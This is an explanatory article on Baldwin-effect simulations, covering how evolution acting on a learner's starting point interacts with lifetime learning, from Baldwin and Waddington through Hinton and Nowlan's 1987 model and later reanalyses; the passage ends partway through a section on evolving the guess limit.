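# Baldwin-effect experiments: what happens when selection acts only on a learner's starting point

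## What does it mean to select only a learner's starting point?

Baldwin-effect experiments are computer simulations in which a population evolves while its members also learn. Each member starts from an inherited state, learns for a while, and then receives a score for how well it does. The members with the best scores leave offspring, which inherit their parents' starting state with a few random changes and have to do the learning again themselves. The name comes from the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that learning could steer evolution even if animals never inherit what their parents learned.

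Such an experiment runs two nested loops. The outer loop selects starting points over generations, and the inner loop is the learning that happens within a single lifetime. The score depends on the result of that learning, but the next generation inherits only the starting point. A starting point may score well because it already contains the right answer, because it makes that answer easy to learn, or because it allows almost anything to be learned. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, and much of the later dispute is about which of them an experiment has produced.

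### Genomes, scores and networks

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. The program writes each candidate solution as a genome, in the simplest case a string of bits, and gives it a score called its fitness. It keeps the fittest genomes and makes new ones from them by mutation and crossover. Mutation changes a genome at random, for instance by flipping each bit with a small probability. Crossover takes part of the genome from one parent and the rest from another. The program then scores the new genomes and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations.

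The fitness landscape maps each possible genome to its fitness score. People picture it as terrain, with similar genomes close together and height representing fitness. A population climbs easily where small changes bring small gains, but it can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness even though higher peaks exist elsewhere.

In most of the later experiments, the learner is an artificial neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the numbers passing along it by a weight. The weights determine how the network responds to an input, so the network learns by changing them. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers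 it, and repeats. The final weights depend partly on the initial weights and on the size of the shifts (the learning rate). An experimenter can put either of these in the genome, along with the wiring, the rule for changing the weights, or the goal of the learning. From here on, "starting point" means everything an individual inherits before it learns.

Data alone rarely determine what a learner will conclude, because many conclusions fit the same examples. A learner's inductive bias is whatever besides the data makes it reach some solutions more readily than others. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* (1996) describes the typical hybrid of evolution and learning in that period as a search on two levels. Evolution varied a network's wiring, and with it the bias, while gradient descent found the weights, using slopes computed by backpropagation.

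### The two loops written out

Call the starting point s, and call everything that happens to the individual during its life e, for experience. Learning turns s into a new state, L(s, e). Let f be the function that scores a state, and let m be a random mutation. One round of Baldwinian selection then goes as follows:

1. The individual starts at s.
2. It learns, and arrives at L(s, e).
3. It receives the score f(L(s, e)).
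4. If it reproduces, its offspring start at s + m.

Changing the last line so that offspring start at L(s, e) + m gives Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring begin where the parent finished. Removing the learning step instead gives the Darwinian baseline, which is the control condition.

| Scheme | Score | Where offspring start |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian baseline | f(s) | s + m |
| Baldwinian selection | f(L(s, e)) | s + m |
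| Lamarckian inheritance | f(L(s, e)) | L(s, e) + m |

The name "Darwinian baseline" can be misleading because Baldwinian selection is also Darwinian in the biologist's sense. In both, offspring inherit nothing that their parents acquired during life.

Unlike the other schemes, Lamarckian inheritance also needs a way to write the learned state back into the genome. This is trivial when the genome is a list of initial weights, because learned weights are the same kind of object. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes a harder case, in which the genome set the bias of a program that built decision trees from data. The program could easily produce a tree from a bias and data, but no known algorithm could derive a bias from the tree.

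Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, wrote the Darwinian, Lamarckian and Baldwinian schemes as one algorithm, with versions that differed by a line or so, and ran them on two standard graph problems. Instead of learning, each candidate went through a short procedure that repaired or improved it. One problem was to find the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined. On one family of large graphs, the average set had about 31 points under the Darwinian baseline, 38 under Lamarckian inheritance and 42 under Baldwinian selection. On the other problem, splitting a graph in two so as to cut as many edges as possible, the Baldwinian and Lamarckian results were almost identical. The Darwinian baseline did worst of the evolutionary schemes overall, but how the other two compared depended on the problem.

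### Three individuals under three schemes

Suppose the genome is a whole number from 0 to 10, which sets where the learner starts. The learner then takes up to two steps, each to the neighbouring number with the higher score, and stops early if neither neighbour scores higher than its current position.

| Starting position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
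| Score at birth | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Score after learning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Individual A starts at position 1, B at 3 and C at 6. A is already on a small peak, so it scores 5 with or without learning. B scores 4 at birth, moves to position 4 and ends with 7. C scores only 1 at birth but moves to position 8 and ends with 6.

Under the Darwinian baseline, A becomes the parent. Under Baldwinian selection, B becomes the parent, and its offspring start near 3, where B was born. Lamarckian inheritance uses the same score, so it also favours B in the first generation; the only difference is that B's offspring start near 4. The Baldwinian and Lamarckian schemes can favour different parents one generation later. Suppose that A, B and C each leave one offspring, without mutation, before any selection takes place. Under the Baldwinian scheme,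 the second generation repeats the first and B's line wins again. Under the Lamarckian scheme, C's offspring starts at 8, takes two more steps and reaches 10, so C's line wins.

Lamarckian inheritance searches better in that example, but a slight change reverses the result. In the changed version, selection acts at once, so only B reproduces, and mutation can move an offspring's starting point by up to two positions. B's Lamarckian descendants start from 4. One that mutates to 5 learns its way back to 4, and 4 goes into its genome. One that mutates to 6 learns its way only to position 8, where it scores 6 and loses to siblings that score 7. The line never leaves the peak at 4. A Baldwinian descendant of B can mutate from 3 to 5, still score 7, and keep 5 in its genome. From there, a mutation to 7 brings a score of 8, and the next mutation can bring a score of 10. Benito and colleagues summarise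 earlier comparisons with a similar pattern, in which Lamarckian inheritance tends to converge faster on easy problems and to get trapped more often on hard ones.

### Two claims under one name

"The Baldwin effect" refers to two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that learning can speed up evolution, and the second is that traits individuals at first have to learn can later become innate.

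Learning speeds up evolution in this example by smoothing the fitness landscape. At birth, the path from the peak at position 4 to the higher one at 10 crosses four positions that are worse than 4, one of them by six points. After learning, only position 6 is worse, by one point. In Turney's account, the fitness of a genome that can learn is roughly the best fitness in its neighbourhood, so selection draws a population toward a peak before any member is born on it. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) meant this when they wrote in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that learning alters the shape of the space in which evolution searches.

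The claim about innateness also requires that learning reduce fitness. Individuals born at 8, 9 and 10 all score 10 after learning, although the first has two steps to learn and the last has none. Their performance at birth differs (6, 8 and 10) but their fitness does not, so selection does not favour being born at 10. If each step of learning subtracts one point, the three scores become 8, 9 and 10, and selection favours the individual with nothing left to learn.

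The cost of learning for a real animal may be energy, mistakes, or the time during which it cannot yet defend itself. Turney adds that learning is unreliable because it depends on having the right experience. When learning has such costs and the environment stays the same for long enough, selection should gradually replace the learned trait with an inborn one. Biologists call the end of this process genetic assimilation. Turney expects no such replacement when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow.

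So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The two effects can even conflict, because levelling the fitness landscape helps a population cross a valley but also removes the advantage of being born at the peak. Turney complained that researchers in evolutionary computation had focused almost entirely on the benefits of learning and neglected its drawbacks, and warned that learning slows evolution in some circumstances.

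### From 1896 to 1953

The idea dates from the 1890s, long before the simulations. Biologists were then arguing over whether offspring inherit what their parents acquire. The German zoologist August Weismann held that the reproductive cells are separate from the rest of the body, so changes to the body do not reach the next generation. Lamarck's followers replied that selection among chance variations could not explain complex instincts, or the steady, directed change they saw in fossils. In 1896 Baldwin, the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed much the same solution. According to Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, Morgan and Baldwin discovered the overlap when both spoke at the same meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences.

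Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, started from the problem of the half-formed instinct, which seems useless until it is complete. An intelligent animal can learn the missing part, which keeps it alive and gives the species time for the rest of the instinct to appear by ordinary variation. Baldwin imagined animals that discover how to grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers. If the skill is vital, only the young that can learn it survive, generation after generation, until some are born with it.

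Morgan, in *On Modification and Variation*, separated modifications, which a body undergoes during life, from variations, which are present in the germ. When conditions change quickly, only individuals that can modify themselves survive. Selection then preserves inborn variations in the same direction as the modification because they help, while variations in the opposite direction hinder. Morgan wrote, "Modification would lead; variation follow in its wake." Osborn, in *The limits of organic selection*, called the result an "apparent but not real transmission of acquired characters".

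Osborn had reservations about this mechanism. Baldwin and Morgan thought that natural selection had produced the ability to adapt during life, whereas Osborn thought it was an inherent property of living matter. He also pointed out that the mechanism cannot explain the evolution of teeth. Use wears teeth down rather than improving them, yet they have evolved in directions just as definite as those of more adaptable parts.

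All three used the name "organic selection". In *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, Griffiths shows that Baldwin originally coined it in 1895 for the way an animal selects among its own movements by trial and error. Griffiths argues that Baldwin redefined the term when credit for the new idea was at stake.

The best-known laboratory result came decades later, from fruit flies. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) exposed pupae to 40 °C for four hours. About a third of the first batch developed wings with a gap in one of the cross-veins, which never happened in that stock at normal temperatures. He bred only from the flies with the gap and repeated the heat treatment in every generation. The share that developed it rose to about 97 per cent. He also reared some pupae from each generation without the heat treatment, and in the fourteenth a few of these had the gap.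 From such flies he bred lines in which 67 to 95 per cent had it at 25 °C without heat shock.

Here a trait that once needed an outside trigger had become hereditary, and Waddington explained this without Lamarck. He argued that the flies already varied enough genetically in how readily they responded to heat, and that selection had concentrated this variation. (When Fanti and colleagues repeated the work in 2017 with DNA sequencing, they traced the wing changes to new mutations, some of them caused by the heat.) But the flies learned nothing, and the gap was of no known use to them. It spread because Waddington selected for it. The experiment shows that selection on a response can produce a trait that no longer needs its trigger, which is only part of what Baldwin had claimed.

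Waddington's paper appeared in the June 1953 issue of the journal *Evolution*, directly after one by the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson that gave the Baldwin effect its name. Simpson broke the effect into three steps, which Radick quotes. Individuals first acquire useful modifications that are not hereditary, then hereditary variants with similar effects appear in the population, and selection spreads those variants. In Griffiths's summary, Simpson accepted that the process was possible and may have happened, but saw no major consequences for evolutionary theory. Simpson also noted that selection might favour learning a trait at one time and being born with it at another, for unrelated reasons, and that this would be two ordinary episodes of selection and no special effect. Showing a special effect requires evidence that the learning helped to bring about the inborn trait.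 Such evidence is very hard to get from fossils or wild animals, but in a simulation the experimenter can switch the learning off and run the same population again.

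## What did Hinton and Nowlan simulate, and why did learning help?

In 1987, the computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan compared simulated evolution with and without learning. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used a simulation or calculation to show how large the Baldwin effect could be. They chose a task that evolution alone could solve only by luck, and gave the individuals in one population a very crude way of learning. That population solved the task within a few dozen generations, while the population without learning never did. The model is small enough that a reader can check most of its behaviour by hand.

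### The model

Each individual has 20 genes, and each gene controls one possible connection in a neural network. A gene comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 puts the connection in, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ?, the plastic allele, installs a switch that the individual sets during its life. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible wirings is useful. All the others are equally worthless, including those with 19 of the 20 connections right. By convention, the useful wiring has every connection present, so a 1 is always right and a 0 is always wrong. The program only needs to check whether all 20 settings are right, so it never runs a network on a task.

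An individual learns by guessing. On each of up to 1,000 trials, it sets all its switches at random, and it stops once it finds the useful wiring, which the model assumes it can recognise. Learning cannot change a 0, so an individual with even one 0 never succeeds.

An individual that succeeds on trial g has the fitness

F = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

A genome of twenty 1s needs no guesses and scores 20, while an individual that never succeeds scores 1. The model penalizes learning by subtracting 0.019 points for each guess, so success on trial 100 gives a score of 18.1 and success on trial 900 a score of 2.9. Two individuals with the same genome can get very different scores by luck.

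The population has 1,000 members. In the first generation, each gene is ? with probability 0.5, and 1 or 0 with probability 0.25 each. The program then carries out 1,000 matings, as Fontanari and Santos (2017) describe in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*. It picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, so an individual that scores 20 is 20 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 1. Each mating produces one offspring by crossover at a single random point, without mutation. As in any Baldwinian scheme, a parent's ? is inherited as a ?, whatever setting the parent found for it.

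Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, rebuilt the simulation and noticed that the number of guesses an individual gets is close to the number of combinations an average learner has to search. An average genome in the first generation has 10 plastic alleles, which allow 1,024 combinations, and each individual gets 1,000 guesses.

### How a spike becomes a slope

Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. A genome with 19 correct genes scores 1, the same as a genome with none, so selection does not favor it. Hinton and Nowlan compared this search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and wrote that adding learning is like having someone tell you when you are getting close.

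Learning helps first by increasing the number of genomes that can succeed. Of about 3.5 billion possible genomes (3^20), only one consists entirely of 1s, but 1,048,576 contain no 0, and an individual with any of these could in principle find the useful wiring. In the first generation, each gene has a 0.75 probability of not being 0, so the probability that none of the 20 genes is 0 is 0.75^20, or 0.0032. About three of the first 1,000 individuals could therefore succeed.

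How good that chance is depends on the number of plastic alleles, q. One guess sets q switches correctly with probability 2^−q. All 1,000 guesses fail with probability (1 − 2^−q)^1000, which makes the chance of success in a lifetime

1 − (1 − 2^−q)^1000

The table gives this chance for genomes with no 0, and the expected fitness that Harvey (1993) calculated for them in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*.

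| Plastic alleles (q) | Chance of success in a lifetime | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | already correct | 20.0 |
| 2 | almost 1 | 19.9 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| 13 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

As the number of plastic alleles falls from 13 to 8, each replacement of a ? with a 1 multiplies the expected fitness by between 1.3 and 1.6. Without learning, all of these genomes would score 1, because none specifies the useful wiring at birth. Learning smooths the fitness landscape in the model by letting selection favour genomes with fewer plastic alleles, since organisms with those genomes succeed more often and sooner.

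The slope covers only part of the landscape. It is nearly flat at the top, where a genome with two plastic alleles does almost as well as a perfect one. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection therefore does little to replace the last few plastic alleles, and about 45 per cent of the alleles in their population were still plastic after 50 generations. The slope is also nearly flat above 14 plastic alleles, and there is none among genomes that contain a 0, because one wrong allele lowers fitness as much as ten do. The population has to reach the slope by chance before selection can move it upward.

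### How much searching the guesses do

Adding up the chances over every possible number of plastic alleles gives an average of about 0.56 successful individuals in the first generation, so a run has a little over a 40 per cent chance of starting with at least one. Belew estimated about two per generation at the start, and reported that his simulations agreed. His estimate assumes that genomes without a 0 have the population's average of 10 plastic alleles, but they average 13.3, because each gene is a ? with probability two-thirds once 0 is excluded.

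When a random member of the first generation guesses once, each connection has a 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 probability of being right, so the whole wiring is right with probability 2^−20. A non-learning individual with genes set to 1 or 0 at random would have the same chance. A thousand individuals making a thousand guesses each therefore search about as much as a million non-learners. They produce somewhat fewer successful individuals, because many of the lucky guesses would come from the same few genomes.

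This supports Hinton and Nowlan's claim that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism. They measured the gain by the number of organisms needed. Their simulation produced 50,000 individuals over 50 generations, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need, but those individuals could make up to 50 million guesses. The comparison is reasonable for an animal, since trying something out takes much less time and energy than producing offspring. The saving is much less obvious for a programmer, who has to compute every trial.

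### How one success spreads

Suppose that one individual with 10 plastic alleles succeeds. It scores about 12 on average and so takes part in about 24 of the next 1,000 matings, compared with about two for an individual with a score of 1. About five in six of the offspring inherit a 0 from the other parent, which leaves nearly four with a chance of success. These have about as many plastic alleles as the successful parent, so roughly half of them succeed. On average, one successful individual therefore leads to two in the next generation and four in the one after.

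While the numbers are this small, the population hardly changes. Belew saw the proportions of the three alleles stay almost constant for several generations and then shift abruptly. He explained that successful individuals are so rare at first that they nearly always mate with unsuccessful ones. When two successful individuals mate, neither has a 0 to pass on, so all their offspring have a chance of succeeding. The 0s then disappear within a few generations, and 1s begin to replace the plastic alleles as well. In Harvey's runs the change typically began between generations 5 and 15.

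The outcome does not depend on the exact starting proportions. Belew also tried a first generation in which 31 per cent of the alleles were 0s. At that rate only about 0.6 genomes in 1,000 contain no 0, compared with 3.2 in the original. The population took longer to start improving, but then followed the same course.

By generation 50 of the original run, the average individual had about eleven 1s and nine plastic alleles. Turney puts the expected fitness of such an individual at about 11.6. Without learning, the expected fitness after the same number of generations is about 1.

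### Why the search failed without learning

Part of the explanation is that perfect genomes are rare. Turney compares the 50,000 individuals in a 50-generation run with the 1,048,576 possible genomes of 1s and 0s. Even if every individual were drawn independently at random from these, the run would have only about a 5 per cent chance of producing the perfect genome. If only a quarter of the alleles are 1s, as in the original first generation, each individual's chance of being perfect is about one in a trillion.

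Crossover, which normally makes a genetic algorithm better than random search, does not help here. It works by spreading small sets of genes that are useful together, but in this task no set of fewer than all 20 genes is useful.

Hinton and Nowlan also said that a perfect genome would be hard to keep even if it appeared, because its offspring would probably lose at least one of the 20 correct alleles unless its mate was nearly identical. They said that without learning, a perfect genome would have fewer than one perfect offspring on average, so it would not spread however often it arose. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, calculated an average of about two perfect offspring in a population where half the alleles are 1s, which is enough for the perfect genome to take over.

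The disagreement depends on how common the correct allele is. If 1s make up a quarter of the alleles, the calculation that Santos and colleagues used gives about 0.7 perfect offspring, which agrees with the 1987 claim. Learning changes the result because an offspring that inherits a ? in place of a 1 can still succeed. With the original starting proportions, a perfect genome would have about six offspring with no 0s. So learning makes a good genome easier to find and makes mating less likely to produce descendants that can't succeed.

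### How far the result reaches

Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. The main limitation they saw was that learning helps in this way only where the landscape would be hard to search without it. They did not claim to know how common such landscapes are in nature. They noted that evolution has evidently succeeded in searching the landscapes it faced, but that learning may already have smoothed them.

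They also distinguished their argument from the more familiar one that animals learn because their surroundings are unpredictable. In the simulation, the useful wiring never changes, and learning is valuable because it helps evolution find that wiring.

A more basic objection is that the individuals do not really learn. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, described the method as random search "and not learning per se", and Belew made the same point. Learning normally means that earlier experience affects later behaviour, but here the five-hundredth guess is no better than the first. Hinton and Nowlan had anticipated this objection. They argued that guessing is reasonable when all wrong answers are equally wrong, and that a better learning method on a more structured task would only strengthen their argument.

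In this task, remembering past guesses would make little difference where successes are rarest. A learner that never repeated a combination would raise its chance of success from 62 to 98 per cent with 10 plastic alleles, but only from 11.5 to 12.2 per cent with 13. A failed guess rules out one combination and gives even a cleverer learner no other useful information.

Better learning strengthens only part of the argument, however. Giving individuals more guesses allows more genomes to reach the solution, but Fontanari and Santos point out that each guess then reduces fitness by less, which weakens selection for being born with the solution.

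The genetics are simplified too, since each gene controls one connection and learning works on the same 20 settings as evolution. Hinton and Nowlan thought that neither simplification was essential, because learning would still smooth the fitness landscape if each gene influenced many connections. Belew noted that in real network models, a network can learn to ignore a connection by giving it a weight of zero, but it cannot learn to use a connection that does not exist. An unneeded inherited connection is therefore easier to correct than a missing one, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's model every inherited mistake is permanent.

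### Cooperation in place of learning

If random guessing is enough, something other than learning might smooth the landscape just as well. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, tested this by removing learning from the model and letting individuals cooperate. The new model has 1,024 individuals, each with 20 genes that are either 1 or 0. The program sorts the individuals at random into groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each gene, at least one member has a 1. Successful groups stay together, and the program reshuffles everyone else at each step.

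A generation lasts 20 steps. Individuals whose group succeeds at the first step are 20 times as likely to become parents as those who never belong to a successful group. Selection does not depend directly on how many 1s an individual has, so a member with few 1s benefits as much from its group's success as a member with many.

At the start, 30 per cent of the alleles are 1s, an average of six per individual. The chance that a random individual has all 20 is about 3 in 100 billion. A random group of four has about a 0.4 per cent chance of having a 1 for every gene among its members, so on average one of the 256 groups succeeds at the first step. That chance rises to 28 per cent when half the alleles are 1s and to 97 per cent when 80 per cent are. With cooperation, much as with guessing, having more 1s improves an individual's chance of success even if it lacks some of the 20.

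In Houghton's runs, the average number of correct genes (1s) rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20. The rise slowed for the same reason as in the 1987 model, because groups whose members each have 16 correct genes already succeed almost every time. When Houghton gave individuals with all 20 an extra advantage as parents, the average rose quickly to 20. Without cooperation, the population did not find the solution.

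Learning is therefore not necessary for the effect. In both models, an incomplete genome gets many chances to be completed, through guessing in one and through other individuals in the other, and a more nearly complete genome succeeds more often. Houghton did not offer cooperation as a rival explanation, because learning and cooperation could operate in the same animals. He expected cooperation to matter mainly for behaviour, where different individuals can contribute different parts of a skill. In a flock of birds, for example, one might recognise a snake and another might know how to drive it off.

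A second experiment by Houghton, in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025), is less direct evidence. It evolved rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change state together according to a fixed rule. A rule scored higher the longer its pattern lasted before dying out, but rules whose patterns never died out got the lowest score. The population had 25 groups of four rules, and offspring of the best group repeatedly replaced the worst group. A group's score was the sum of its members' scores in one version and its best member's score in the other.

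After 5,000 generations, the best rule in a typical run scored 48.5 with the sum and 149 with the best member. Houghton attributes the gain to variety, because a strong member protected weaker ones that might later lead to useful rules. In a typical run with the sum, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same score, compared with 29 with the best member. Each rule ran alone, so no member could fill a gap in another. This benefit of cooperation differs from the slope in the 1987 model.

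Watson, Reil and Pollack had tried a closer copy of that model years earlier, in *Mutualism, Parasitism, and Evolutionary Adaptation*. They kept the three alleles but let other organisms fill in the plastic ones. They used two species of 500 organisms each, which bred separately, and tested every organism in 1,000 random groups with members of the other species. An organism's fitness was 1 plus the number of its groups that got all 20 settings right. Half the time, the group contained only the organism itself, which put organisms that relied on partners at a disadvantage.

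In the run they describe, successful groups became established after about 225 generations, and wrong alleles almost vanished. About 125 generations later, only one of the two species produced organisms that had all 20 correct alleles and needed no partner. Once nearly every member of that species had all 20, an organism of the other species did equally well with one gap or with ten, so selection stopped filling the gaps. The second species survived as a parasite of the first.

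## Did the learned solution ever become innate?

The learned solution did not become innate in the 1987 run. After 50 generations the average individual still had nine plastic alleles, so its first guess was right about once in 512 times. It had to find the useful wiring by trial and error, as its ancestors had. Turney therefore treats the experiment as an illustration of the first claim in the Baldwin effect, that learning can speed up evolution. The second claim is that learned traits can become innate. The philosopher Papineau defines a Baldwin effect as a trait becoming innate as a result of first being learned.

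Later researchers ran the model for much longer and also ran it without learning. The genome of twenty 1s took over the population in about one run in six. How much learning contributed to this depends on the comparison used.

### Why selection stalls near the end

Near the solution, where guessing almost always succeeds, an individual with q plastic alleles needs 2^q guesses on average. At 0.019 points a guess, its expected fitness is close to

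20 − 0.019 × 2^q

An individual with five plastic alleles needs 32 guesses on average and has a fitness of about 19.4. An individual with one needs two guesses and has a fitness of 19.96, and an individual with none has a fitness of 20. Replacing a ? with a 1 always halves the number of guesses, but this saves 512 guesses when an individual needs 1,024 and only one when it needs two.

Replacing the last plastic allele raises fitness by 0.19 per cent. Each generation has 1,000 matings with two parents each, so the average individual takes part in two. If everyone else has one plastic allele, an individual with none can expect to take part in 2.004 matings. The actual number typically varies by about 1.4 in either direction by chance.

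Belew found the same weakness a little earlier in the process. In his version the population stalled with about 30 per cent of its alleles plastic, or six per individual. An individual with five plastic alleles had an advantage of only about 3 per cent over one with six. The proportions hardly changed between the early generations and generation 500, but Belew believed that the plastic alleles were still declining very slowly towards zero.

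### Harvey's persistent question marks

Harvey showed that this was wrong, because weak selection leaves the outcome largely to chance. If 300 of 1,000 individuals carry an allele that has no effect on fitness, the probability that exactly 300 carry it in the next generation is under 3 per cent. The number changes at random from generation to generation, which geneticists call drift, until everyone has the allele or nobody does. The model has no mutation, so an allele that disappears never comes back. Once every individual has a ? at some gene, no descendant can be born with the complete solution.

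Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations each. In 19 of the runs, at least one gene had become plastic (?) in every individual. Plastic alleles made up 6 to 20 per cent of the total, averaging 11 per cent, or a little over two genes in 20. In four runs the whole population had become identical, with two to four genes permanently plastic.

Drift is only half of Harvey's explanation. For an allele with a fitness advantage s in a population of N, the usual approximation for the probability of taking over is

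(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where p is the share of the population that already carries it. With the 0.19 per cent advantage of the last 1 over the last ?, a 1 that half the population carries takes over 87 per cent of the time. If only a tenth carry it, the figure is 32 per cent. So a great deal depends on how common each 1 is when strong selection ends.

The first successful individual largely determines which genes stay plastic. Harvey marked its genes and found that within about ten generations they typically made up at least half of the population's genes. Selection spreads this genome because it has no 0s, and its particular mixture of 1s and ?s spreads with it. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. It explains how four genes could end up permanently plastic in one run, even though selection against a fourth plastic allele is strong enough to overcome drift in a population where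 both alleles are common.

Harvey could not account for the 45 per cent level of plastic alleles in the original paper, which was far outside the range of his own runs. He suggested that the program might have had a quirk, or that the graph might have been drawn by hand as a rough indication. Belew's figure of 30 per cent also puzzled him. Plastic alleles therefore persist reliably in the model, but the level at which they settle is not a dependable result.

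### Running the model to the end

Fontanari and Santos pointed out that nobody had measured how often the correct genome takes over completely. They used the original settings and followed each run until every individual had twenty 1s, or until a 0 or a ? had taken over some gene and made that impossible. One typical run ended in generation 91, when a ? took over a gene. Depending on the settings, they needed between 100,000 and 100 million runs to get reliable figures. To save time, they drew the number of guesses an individual needed from its probability distribution instead of simulating each guess.

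With learning, the correct genome took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. The original run lasted 50 generations, far too few to show this. Harvey's result is compatible with that rate, since 20 runs would produce at most one success about 13 per cent of the time.

The learned solution became partly innate in the 1987 population, a change called partial genetic assimilation. The average number of correct inborn connections rose from five to eleven, and about 55 per cent of the alleles were 1s. If selection had merely removed the 0s from the first generation, a third of the remaining alleles would have been 1s and two-thirds plastic, so the 1s had also gained on the plastic alleles. Fontanari and Santos were therefore a little too severe in concluding that the 1987 paper and its many replications had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn. But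 the change in the genome brought almost no change in performance at birth, because in this task an individual born with eleven correct connections initially performs no better than one born with five.

Even the complete takeover is a Baldwin effect only in a broad sense. Santos and colleagues argue that the effect Baldwin proposed requires new genes, whereas genetic assimilation can use existing variation. In this model, the first generation contains every correct allele, and selection only has to combine them, much as it did in Waddington's flies.

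### Was learning necessary?

Fontanari and Santos estimated that without learning, the correct genome would take over in about one run in ten million. They got this figure by fitting a curve to runs in which more than 34 per cent of the alleles were 1s at the start, and extending it down to the original 25 per cent. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the rate with learning is about six orders of magnitude higher, so even a large error would not close the gap.

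Two years earlier, Santos and colleagues got a very different result without learning by starting with equal numbers of 1s and 0s and no plastic alleles.

| Population of 1,000 with 20 genes | Alleles at the start (1 / 0 / ?) | Runs in which the correct genome took over | Average time in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, up to 1,000 guesses | 25% / 25% / 50% | 16.7% | 2,026 generations |
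| No learning | 25% / 25% / 50% | about 1 in 10 million (extrapolated) | not estimated |
| No learning | 50% / 50% / none | 17.2% | 174 generations |

In the last case, the outcome depends on whether a perfect genome appears before drift removes the correct allele from one gene or another. A perfect genome appears about once in 1,000 generations, and if one appears in time, it spreads quickly. This happens more often in larger populations. With 10,170 individuals, the correct genome took over in at least 99 per cent of runs, and with 100,000 the average time fell to 28 generations.

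Santos and colleagues also calculated that in an infinite population without mating, the correct genome would take over within about 15 generations, even if only a quarter of the alleles were 1s. We can learn little about search from this result, because an infinite population contains the correct genome from the start and selection only has to make it more common.

Whether learning helps depends on which non-learning population is the control. One control switches off learning in the original population, which makes every ? as useless as a 0 and leaves only a quarter of the alleles good. This compares the same genomes with and without learning, and the learners do far better. The other control, the half-and-half population, replaces each ? with a 1 or a 0 at random, which tests whether plastic alleles are better than fixed ones. By that test, learning doesn't help the solution become innate,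 because the two populations reach the correct genome about equally often and the learners take more than ten times as long.

The first claim has better support. The useful wiring usually starts to spread in learning populations within a few dozen generations, while about five in six of the half-and-half populations never acquire it. However, Santos and colleagues refuted the stronger claim that evolution without learning could never solve the problem. They also estimated that 1,000 learners with 1,000 guesses each do about as well as 100,000 individuals that cannot learn, so one extra organism is equivalent to about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had considered a single guess almost equivalent to a whole organism.

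Their title calls the speeding up of evolution an illusion, but they concluded more narrowly that the Baldwin effect is not needed in this scenario. They wrote that evidence from real organisms should decide whether the effect happens in nature.

### How many guesses are best?

A higher limit on guesses helps a population find the solution but weakens selection for being born with it, because each guess lowers fitness less.

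Fontanari and Santos varied the limit on guesses for genomes of 15, 18 and 20 genes. The correct genome took over most often when the limit was about 2^(0.4L), where L is the number of genes. For 20 genes that is 2^8, or 256 guesses, a quarter of the number in the original. Half the alleles are plastic at the start, so an average individual has 2^(0.5L) combinations to try, which is why the best limit grows exponentially with L. The exponent 0.4 is a fit to these simulations, all with 1,000 individuals, and not a general law.

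Cutting the number of guesses from 1,000 to 256 lowers the average number of successful individuals in the first generation from about 0.56 to 0.19, so the population takes longer to get started. But the last plastic allele then lowers fitness by about 0.75 per cent, four times as much as with 1,000 guesses. By the formula for drift, a final 1 carried by a tenth of the population would spread to the whole population 78 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

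Belew noted how carefully Hinton and Nowlan matched the number of guesses to the number of combinations, and considered the balance of their settings elegant. Fontanari and Santos replied that 1,000 guesses was far from the best choice for producing the Baldwin effect. Both points hold, because 1,000 guesses works well for discovering the solution but is too many for making it innate. The match matters for discovery. According to Santos and colleagues, if the genome grows to 30 genes and the limit stays at 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners needs more than 1,000 generations to find the solution.

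In one experiment, Belew made learning easier by letting successful parents pass on a hint outside the genome, which gave their offspring a 60 per cent chance of setting each plastic connection correctly instead of 50. An individual with ten plastic alleles then needed about 165 guesses on average instead of 1,024. The population improved sooner, but after the rapid changes about 80 per cent of its alleles were plastic and only 20 per cent were 1s, so most of the solution still had to be learned.

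### Why selection does not find the best number

Fontanari and Santos let the limit on guesses evolve by adding a gene for it, with starting values spread evenly from 1 to 2,000. In 100,000 runs in which the correct genome took over, the surviving limits were mostly large, not close to the 256 guesses that make an innate solution most likely.

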